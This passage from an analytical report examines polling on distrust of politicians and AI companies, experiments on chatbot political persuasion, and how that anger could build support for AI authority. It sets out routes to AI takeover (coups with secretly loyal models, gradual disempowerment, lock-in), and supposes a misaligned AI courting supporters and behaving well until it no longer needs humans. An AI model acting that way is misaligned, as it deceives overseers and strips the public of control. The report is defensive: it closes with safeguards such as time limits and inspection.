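It is also unclear how much of this distrust is new. Lahiri cites Pew figures showing that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37 per cent in 2021 to 52 per cent. Among adults under 30 it reached 55 per cent, although voters of that age were the keenest on AI rule in the Heartland poll. Gallup found that the share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31 to 39 per cent between 2025 and 2026, but it had been 40 per cent in 2023, so opinion may be fluctuating as much as it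 is hardening.

### Opposition to data centres

People also object to the data centres that house the AI industry's computers. Lahiri describes a public backlash against plans to build them across the United States, even where developers offer incentives such as job guarantees. Wilkins reports that 60 per cent of young adults in the Generation Lab poll wanted the industry to slow construction. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that data centres became prominent in major races before the November 2026 midterm elections.

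Lahiri attributes much of the opposition to people seeing no clear personal benefit from the data centres being built around them. A town might oppose a data centre for the same reasons it would oppose a chemical plant, and some opponents presumably use chatbots every day. The backlash is therefore good evidence that people dislike having data centres nearby but weak evidence of what they think about AI.

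National polls suggest that AI is a low priority. Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, reports on a September survey of 1,502 registered voters for a group founded by Alex Bores, a politician whom the AI industry had campaigned against. Voters of both parties thought the American public should decide the future of AI, rather than billionaires in Silicon Valley, but they ranked AI last of 13 issues they cared about. The low ranking is the more informative result, because few people would defend billionaires when asked such a question and because the ranking did not suit the sponsor.

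Still, a planned data centre gives people who are angry at a powerful industry something local to resist. An AI ruler that needed more data centres would have to persuade or overrule these people.

### Trusting the chatbot and distrusting its maker

In the Collective Intelligence Project's international survey, Agnew found a large gap between people's trust in AI companies and their trust in chatbots, even though the companies decide how chatbots behave. The last column is 100 minus the sum of the other two.

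| | Trust | Distrust | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | 34.6% | 36.9% | 28.5% |
| AI chatbots | 56.6% | 15.5% | 27.9% |

If the same people answered both questions, at least 22 per cent (56.6 − 34.6) trusted chatbots without trusting the companies that make them. Some or all of these people could have been neutral towards the companies rather than distrustful.

One explanation is that people judge chatbots by their own experience and AI companies by the news. Someone may find a chatbot helpful for writing a job application, then read that the company behind it has copied books or raised electricity prices. Similarly, many Americans have long liked their own member of Congress while disliking Congress as a whole.

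The gap may be smaller in the United States, because Agnew's respondents came from many countries and were unusually positive about chatbots. In December 2025, YouGov found that 41 per cent of Americans distrusted AI, while 15.5 per cent of Agnew's respondents distrusted chatbots. But YouGov asked about "AI", which may bring to mind killer robots and lost jobs as well as chatbots.

People may still trust AI tools even when they are angry at the companies that make them. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that chatbot use had risen substantially since 2024, with about a quarter of adults using chatbots daily, although more people expected AI to harm society than to benefit it. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also found that use of AI had risen while opinions of it had worsened. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) found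 that people's most positive associations with AI companies were access to information and scientific research, which suggests that any goodwill the companies have comes from what their products do.

But people can use something without trusting it, just as they use banks they dislike. In YouGov's American survey, 35 per cent used AI every week and only 5 per cent trusted it a lot, so at least 30 per cent used it regularly without trusting it a lot. Rising use shows that anger hasn't driven customers away, but it doesn't show that they would accept AI having more authority.

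Alternatively, trust in the tool may collapse once people connect it with its maker. DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment gives some support for this, since a short warning that ChatGPT was biased against people's party made it less persuasive. Complaints about Grok show that some users already blame a chatbot's owner for its politics. Neither case shows how people react when they remember the owner but have no particular evidence of bias. A survey could test this by showing half its respondents the name and photograph of a company's chief executive just before asking everyone whether they trust the company's chatbot.

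Both could be true, depending on how much authority the AI has. Someone who wants help with a recipe has little reason to think about who owns the chatbot, and can switch to another chatbot far more easily than to another tax system. A proposal to let a company's AI set taxes would also have opponents, who would keep reminding people of the company. Trust that depends on people not thinking about a chatbot's owner would therefore be least useful in a campaign for AI rule.

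### Asking a distrusted government for rules

The public distrusts politicians but wants them to control AI. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don't Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) cites an October Reuters/Ipsos poll in which most American voters thought the Trump administration and Congress were not taking the risks of AI seriously enough and wanted the government to write new regulations. In April 2025, Quinnipiac University (2025) found that 69 per cent of Americans said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, while 15 per cent disagreed. Lahiri cites a survey of Europeans for the European Commission, in which 84 per cent agreed that AI and robots need careful management.

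RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* describes voters who lack confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. In the AP-NORC poll, 39 per cent of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well, while about 80 per cent thought it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. At least about 19 per cent must have given both answers.

People can distrust a government and still want it to regulate AI companies, because only a government can make a company obey a rule it dislikes. Officials and courts would apply the rules, and citizens in many democracies trust them more than parliaments.

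Ortutay and Sanders spoke to Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah who was frustrated that the government was letting AI companies do whatever they wanted. People who wanted to be rid of government would be unlikely to complain that it was doing too little. In Easton's terms, people can have low specific support for current leaders and still support the system that gives those leaders their powers.

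People disagree about which part of government should oversee AI. In a Fox News poll, 28 per cent of voters wanted the technology industry itself to do it, 26 per cent chose state governments, 24 per cent Congress and 11 per cent the president. The industry came first only because the 61 per cent who wanted government oversight were split among three options. Still, more than a quarter of voters would let AI companies supervise themselves, so distrust of these companies is far from universal.

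For most people, then, distrust of politicians doesn't mean wanting government gone, at least where AI is concerned. But a minority may feel differently. In the AP-NORC poll, about a fifth of adults did not consider human control of AI very important. Pew found that 4 per cent wanted AI to play a big role in governing, a share small enough to fit within that fifth. Someone could also want strict human control and still accept an AI in office, as long as people could remove it.

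### AI that isn't tied to a company

People might distrust an AI less if no technology company owned it. A government could run its own, which would address the complaint about billionaires but bring back the one about politicians. Albania's Diella is open to both complaints, because a state agency under investigation built it on models from OpenAI and Microsoft.

State-run AI would probably have more public support where people trust their government to manage the technology. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that people in Southeast Asian countries trust their own governments most to regulate AI, while North Americans and Europeans are more sceptical. But people who trust their government to regulate AI may not want to be governed by its AI. In October 2026, YouGov asked a slightly more relevant question in *How much, if at all, would you trust an AI chatbot* (2026), which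 was about a chatbot run by the US federal government to answer Americans' questions about government services. Even people who trusted that chatbot completely might not want it to make laws.

An open model is one that anyone can download and run. Once the developer publishes it, they can't secretly change the copies that others hold, and rival groups can test the same version. This would help with the fear that an owner might secretly bias the system. But the developer would still have influenced how the model was trained, and suspicion would shift to whoever chose the official version, ran it and decided when to update it. Many voters may also not know what an open model is, so openness would help only if someone they trusted explained it.

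The third option is an independent body, such as a university consortium or a public trust. In the Generation Lab poll, 36 per cent of young Americans thought an independent expert body should set the rules for AI, close to the 40 per cent who wanted the US government to regulate it. This suggests some demand for a neutral body to oversee AI, which is very different from support for an AI that oversees people. Independence is also fragile. The Federal Reserve is formally independent, yet telling Americans which president had appointed its chair changed their views on replacing the chair with a machine.

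None of these surveys described the same AI ruler under different owners, so it isn't known whether people who reject a company's AI would accept an open, state-run or independent one. The AP-NORC result suggests a limit to how much support a change of owner could win. An AI that answered to nobody would be independent of billionaires and politicians, but it would also be outside the human control that about eight in ten Americans want their government to protect.

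## How anger at elites could be turned into support for an AI's authority

No country has a mass movement for AI rule. Surveys find that many people distrust politicians, many trust a chatbot more than their representatives, and a few per cent would let an AI decide alone. Turning these scattered attitudes into political power would take an organiser, which would not have to be an AI.

### Who could benefit

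A human leader could rule in an AI's name. The leader's party would do the organising, and its supporters would believe that the AI makes the decisions and the leader only carries them out. They would be wrong if the leader could change the AI's instructions. A president who cut pensions or arrested a rival could say that the AI had decided, and critics would struggle to prove otherwise. Some supporters might like the arrangement because they thought the AI was incorruptible and no human could overrule it, and so back a dictator without realising it.

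A company could gain power with much less public enthusiasm. It would need contracts, lobbyists and officials who came to depend on its product. Those officials would believe they were buying a service they could cancel, so they would not know they were helping the company gain power. A company that openly asked to govern would probably do badly, since only a third of Americans have confidence in technology company leaders. It would do better to supply the system and let a popular politician present it.

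An AI pursuing its own aims could build support through people it had persuaded or paid, or through its everyday conversations with users. Its supporters would probably believe that it shared their cause and that humans could switch it off. There is no good evidence that an AI has ever tried to build a political following for itself, but users have campaigned to keep a model. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, so many people complained that the company restored it for paying customers within days. Wanting to keep a tool or companion is very different from wanting an AI to govern, but a misaligned AI with users like these would have some defenders even if it hadn't tried to recruit them.

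People who knowingly support an AI's authority would most likely be persuaded by the argument about corruption. A commission that can reject an AI's advice can take a bribe to reject it, as the plans for Diella showed. Someone who cares above all about bribery might conclude, without being deceived, that no politician, judge or voter should be able to interfere with the AI. But that person would be overlooking the risk that the AI's own aims are bad, and the same rule would stop people from correcting it.

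### From a scandal to a system that is hard to remove

Bribery scandals have discredited governing parties many times, leading voters to look for someone untainted. In the early 1990s, a bribery investigation that began in Milan helped to destroy Italy's governing parties, and in 1994 Silvio Berlusconi, a media owner who had never held office, became prime minister. But the outsiders who gain from scandals have been people, not AI systems, and they usually promise to speak for voters, which is what distrustful citizens in the British and Dutch panel studies seem to want.

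Next, somebody offers an AI as the clean alternative. Albania's government has done this, though the offer came from a prime minister who had been in power for 12 years, not from an angry outsider. It is much less certain that voters would reward such an offer, since the candidates who promised to follow a machine lost, most of them very badly.

The AI then does well at small tasks, such as checking invoices and issuing permits. This is plausible, and the British experiment by Wuttke and colleagues found that reading about an efficient AI raised people's trust in government. But liking the service may not lead people to want the AI to govern. König found that different attitudes predict support for each, and the workers who had an algorithm as their boss became no keener on algorithms in public policy.

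An AI's powers can grow without voters approving each extension, because officials can present each one as an ordinary purchase of software. Schneier on Security's *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) argues that AI has already entered many parts of democratic government, largely without the public's notice or consent. But the systems in use mostly apply rules that people wrote, and governments sometimes stop using them, as Amsterdam did when it suspended its welfare fraud program.

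Supporters could accuse critics of the system of defending corruption. The accusation would be hard to answer because it would sometimes be true. People who live off bribes would have a reason to oppose the system, and an honest judge might want the same right of appeal as a crooked contractor. There is little evidence on how well this tactic would work. In Albania, it was the opposition that alleged corruption, calling Diella a device for hiding graft.

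Finally, the government can no longer remove the AI, because the staff who used to do its work have left or the law requires a large majority to do so. Organisations become dependent on software in this way, but no known public AI with power over laws or budgets has become impossible to remove.

The whole route is less likely than any one of its six steps. If each step had a 50 per cent chance of following from the one before, the chance of completing all six would be under 2 per cent (0.5⁶ ≈ 0.016). At 80 per cent each, it would be 26 per cent. Nobody knows the real probabilities, and these calculations leave out routes that skip some of the steps. For example, an AI's powers could widen without a scandal because it was cheaper than officials.

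### How far a conversation with an AI can change political views

A campaign for AI rule could use AI to make its case. Two studies published in December 2025 measured how well chatbots persuade people about politics.

In a study published in Nature, Hause Lin and colleagues asked 2,306 Americans how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris in 2024, then had each exchange messages with a chatbot that argued for one of the two. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them. The researchers repeated the experiment before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland.

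In the much larger study in Science, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation.

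The American, Canadian and Polish figures in the table come from Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*.

| Who talked to the chatbot | Average shift towards its side, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Likely Trump voters, pro-Harris chatbot | 3.9 points |
| Likely Harris voters, pro-Trump chatbot | 1.5 points |
| Canadian and Polish voters who opposed the chatbot's candidate | About 10 points |
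| British adults, typical version of the chatbot | 9.4 points |
| British adults, most persuasive version (estimate) | 15.9 points |

David Rand, a senior author of both studies, said in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* that the American shift was "not a huge effect" but substantially bigger than the effect of campaign advertisements. The shift is measured in points on a scale rather than in votes, so someone who moved from 20 to 30 would still be an opponent.

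Much of the effect also faded. In the British study, 36 to 42 per cent of it remained a month after people talked to GPT-4o, so a 10-point shift would have shrunk to about 4 points. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, say roughly a third of the effect in Lin's study lasted a month.

But many people talk to the same assistant repeatedly. Suppose each monthly conversation adds 10 points to support and 40 per cent of any shift survives each month. Support would be 10 points higher after the first conversation and 14 points higher after the second (4 + 10), and the increase would level off at about 17 points (10 ÷ (1 − 0.4)). This is only an illustration, because nobody has shown that the tenth conversation works as well as the first, and people might get bored or suspicious.

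The chatbots persuaded people mainly by making factual claims. Telling a model to use plenty of information and evidence made it 27 per cent more persuasive than just telling it to be as persuasive as it could. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. But the extra claims were often wrong. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use plenty of information, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The errors may have been a by-product, because telling a model to make up information did not make it more persuasive. A chatbot arguing that politicians are corrupt would also have plenty of true examples to use.

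AI can now also persuade people in written conversation better than skilled humans can. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with ordinary people, professional canvassers and elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win cash bonuses, yet the AI shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than they did. Its replies averaged 294 words and came almost instantly, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took a minute and a half.

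When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, debaters who had trained against it did as well as the AI. Its advantage therefore seems to come from how much it can say in a short time. That would help less at a public meeting or on a doorstep, where people hear one argument at a time.

In one of the 2026 experiments, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to give real money to Save the Children. This is the best evidence so far that such conversations can affect people's actions as well as their opinions, but giving to a well-known children's charity is much easier to agree to than giving an AI power over the country.

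None of these experiments asked people to support AI rule. People's views on it may be easier to change than their views on Trump, because most have probably thought about it much less. In Massachusetts, chatbots shifted opinions on legalising psychedelic drugs by more than 10 points. But people with weak opinions are just as easy to win back, and opponents could use the same models. Critics could also point out that a chatbot arguing for its own authority has an obvious interest in the outcome.

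Getting people to listen may be the hardest part. The researchers paid their participants, but outside an experiment people can close the window or hear from the other side a minute later. A campaign chatbot would attract mainly people who already cared about politics. An assistant that hundreds of millions of people already used for recipes and tax questions would not have this problem, so a hidden bias in it could matter more than an open campaign.

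### People who want to tear the system down

Some people are so angry that they would support almost anything that hurt the people in charge. *The "Need for Chaos" and Motivations to Share Hostile Political Rumors* (Petersen, Osmundsen and Arceneaux, 2023) reports on this attitude in eight surveys of 10,921 Americans between 2018 and 2022. It defines the need for chaos as a wish to start afresh by destroying the existing order. The questionnaire asks people, for example, whether they sometimes "just feel like destroying beautiful things", and whether they can't help thinking "just let them all burn" when they think about political and social institutions.

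Most people disagreed with the statements, and the average score was 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1 in the survey that the researchers used to develop the questionnaire. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, reported in Science News' *Why some chaos-seekers just want to watch the world burn*, about 15 per cent of Americans leaned towards chaos and 5 per cent scored highest. Some of that 5 per cent may have been joking, a common problem with rare opinions. Petersen and colleagues got similar results when they added statements in favour of order, so a habit of agreeing with everything is unlikely to explain most of the high scores.

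An increase of one standard deviation in the need for chaos (0.22 on the scale) went with a rise of about 10 percentage points in willingness to share damaging rumours about politicians. It made little difference whether the rumour concerned Democrats or Republicans, even among people who belonged to one of the parties. When asked why they would share a rumour, people with a stronger need for chaos were more likely than others to say they wanted to mobilise people against groups they disliked or to amuse their friends, but no more likely to say that the rumour was true.

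The attitude was most closely linked to a feeling of having personally lost status. It was especially strong in people who both felt marginalised and would take risks to gain status. According to *Initial examination of the Need for Chaos (Revised) Scale in German*, researchers regard it as a mindset that arises from both personality and circumstances, not a stable trait. A recession or a wave of job losses could therefore make it more common. AI might itself cause those job losses, but people who had lost their careers to AI would be unlikely supporters of rule by AI.

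Chaos-seekers would be most useful at the start, when a scandal spreads and the people in charge lose their reputations. They would make poor loyalists afterwards, because an AI in office would soon be part of the established order and they might spread rumours about it just as readily. In surveys from Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States, *Some people just want to watch the world burn* found that some chaos-seekers wanted to rebuild society while others enjoyed destruction for its own sake. Only those who want to rebuild have much reason to care what an AI would do with power.

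### Coups and gradual disempowerment

Two well-known scenarios in which humans lose power to AI, or to a few people who control it, depend little on persuading the public.

In 2025 Tom Davidson and colleagues described how a small group could use AI to carry out a coup. AI systems would replace the soldiers and officials who might otherwise refuse to take part, as with the drone army Yarvin imagined. Davidson and colleagues worried about three developments in particular. A head of government could fill the army and civil service with AI systems that obeyed no one else. Developers could train a model to be secretly loyal to them, so that it served them even after a ministry had adopted it. A few people could keep the most capable models to themselves and use them to plan, hack or design weapons.

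Popular support would matter mostly before such a coup. Voters could elect the leader who bought the systems, or believe assurances that armed robots are harder to bribe than generals. Once the systems obeyed one person, protest would have little effect. An elected leader who gradually dismantled courts and elections would need voters' support for longer than a group that seized power overnight.

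A person who took power with AI's help might not keep it. A leader who relied on AI because people would not cooperate couldn't easily use those same people to supervise it. If the AI systems had aims of their own, the coup would have put them in charge of the army even though nobody had voted for AI rule.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a slower process that requires no plot. They argue that governments serve people partly because people vote, but also because governments need them. Citizens pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army, and even a dictator needs enough of them to cooperate. As AI takes over this work, a government loses reasons to care what its citizens want. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to an oil state, which can ignore its people because its money comes from oil.

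Elections could continue during this process. Politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass and how to write them, and citizens would find those laws harder to understand or challenge. Life might improve at first. Kulveit and colleagues expect that such a state could have less crime, less petty corruption and better public services. People who had wanted AI to clean up politics would see these improvements as signs that it was working.

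Gradual disempowerment would therefore need acceptance but not enthusiasm. Governments and companies would adopt AI because it was cheaper or a rival had done so. Public anger at officials would speed adoption by weakening the people most likely to object, such as civil servants whose jobs were at risk. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while governments still needed human workers, citizens would keep much of their influence.

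### When 4 per cent of voters could matter

In several surveys about AI in government, about 4 per cent of people give the most favourable answer. Whether a group of that size could get into parliament depends on the electoral system. Denmark gives seats to any party that wins 2 per cent of the vote, so a party with 4 per cent would get about seven of the 179 seats. Germany generally requires 5 per cent, or victories in three constituencies. In 2025 the German left-wing populist party BSW won just under 5 per cent of the vote and got no seats.

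Even seven seats are worth much more in some parliaments than in others. In this invented example, a government needs 90 seats.

| | Close election | Clear result |
|---|---|---|
| Left-wing parties | 87 seats | 97 seats |
| Right-wing parties | 85 seats | 75 seats |
| AI party | 7 seats | 7 seats |
| Can the AI party choose the government? | Yes | No |

After the close election, either side could govern with the AI party's help, and the AI party could ask for something in return. It probably wouldn't get AI rule, because the other 172 members would have to give up their own power, but it might get an AI in charge of procurement. The larger parties could also avoid needing its help by governing together, as Danish parties from the left and right did after the 2022 election.

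Support in a survey doesn't always translate into votes, however. Four per cent of the Danish electorate is about 170,000 people. The Synthetic Party needed about 20,000 signatures to stand, fewer than one in eight of them, and got far fewer. Perhaps most had never heard of the party or took it for a work of art, but if so few would sign a form, the group is unlikely to sustain a government.

Passive acceptance by many people matters more once an AI has power. Changing the Danish constitution requires a referendum in which a majority of voters, and at least 40 per cent of the electorate, support the change. Suppose the constitution gave an AI control of the budget, and Denmark held a referendum on ending that control. If 55 per cent of the electorate voted and 70 per cent of them supported the change, that would be only 38.5 per cent of the electorate (0.55 × 0.7). The AI would keep control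 of the budget, although only 16.5 per cent of the electorate had voted for that.

In 1939, when a new Danish constitution needed approval from 45 per cent of the electorate, about 92 per cent of those who voted supported it, but turnout was so low that it narrowly failed. The same rule would make it very hard to put an AI into the constitution. A small committed group would need a close election and a willing partner to get an AI into office. Once it was there, millions of people with no strong opinion could keep it in office by not voting.

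A few supporters could also matter if they had the right jobs. Ten engineers who maintained a government's AI could do more to protect it from removal than 170,000 voters.

### Why angry voters might not stay loyal

Populist voters want to be heard, and AI rule would give them less say than they have now. König found that people with a populist idea of democracy tended to reject it, which is a good reason to doubt that an openly proposed AI government would win them over. They may be easier to win over if a leader claims that the AI expresses the people's will. Matsuda promised roughly that in Tama, and populist voters have often accepted leaders who claimed to speak for them while giving them little control. They might notice their lack of control only when the AI's decisions differed from what they wanted.

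Most of the steps by which an AI could gain authority don't require loyal supporters. A government can buy the software, give it more powers and let experienced staff retire while the public does nothing. People who tell pollsters that an AI should replace parliament may just be complaining, and may not be willing to attend a rally or defend a data centre. The tiny votes for AI candidates support this view. Loyal supporters become important only if somebody tries to remove the AI, and by then the people who run it, supply it or benefit from it may defend it for their own reasons.

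Support could also collapse when people saw that they had lost control. In the experiment by Wuttke and colleagues, most people who read about one of AI's drawbacks wanted the state to use less AI. How much this would help depends on timing. The invented council that let a program write its budget could still do without the program after seven years but not after eight, so a public that turned against it in year nine would be angry but unable to remove it.

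Even in year nine, the AI would depend on people to repair its computers and keep the electricity on. A system with misaligned aims would therefore have good reason to behave well until machines could do that work too. Its supporters might be right about its record and still not know what it would do later.

### What would make the route harder

Honest government would remove much of the appeal of rule by AI. Kelly's experiment suggests that restoring some trust in politicians makes people slightly more democratic, and Petersen and colleagues think that reducing the need for chaos requires policies that address people's real frustrations. Punishing corruption also shows that human institutions can correct themselves. In Albania, human prosecutors brought the case against officials at the agency that built Diella. A party claiming that only AI can cure bribery would have to explain how prosecutors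 brought that case without it.

People should also know who controls an AI system. Vargiu and Nai recommend telling people when they are talking to an AI, being open about the goals its developers trained it to pursue, and limiting the use of AI in political campaigns. Telling people they are talking to an AI would do little on its own, since Waldron reports that participants in both of the December 2025 studies knew this and the AI still changed their views. Saying who is paying for the chatbot and what they have told it to argue would probably help more, since DiGiuseppe and Robison's warning about bias made ChatGPT less persuasive.

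Disclosure works only if somebody can check it, because a company that had given its model a secret loyalty would not disclose it. Stephan Lewandowsky, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, asked in Scientific American how anyone would detect a model that its makers had designed with an antidemocratic ideology. Inspectors would need access to a model's training and the power to stop a government from using the model. Davidson and colleagues also want to keep any one person from having sole control of the most capable systems. That would make it harder to rule in an AI's name.

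These measures would do less against gradual disempowerment, which involves no wrongdoer with something to disclose. Kulveit and colleagues admit that no one has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping it. They suggest measuring it, for example by tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make. A government could similarly track its own decisions and publish how often officials overruled the AI. If that number fell to zero, it could mean either that the AI had become very good or that officials had stopped checking its decisions.

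The most direct protection against permanent AI rule is a time limit. For example, an AI's authority over the budget could end every two years unless parliament voted to renew it. Its supporters would then have to win a majority again each time, whereas in the Danish example indifference was enough to keep the AI in office. Parliament would also have to keep paying officials who could prepare a budget without the AI. Otherwise, members who wanted the AI gone would still vote to renew its authority, because the alternative would be no budget.
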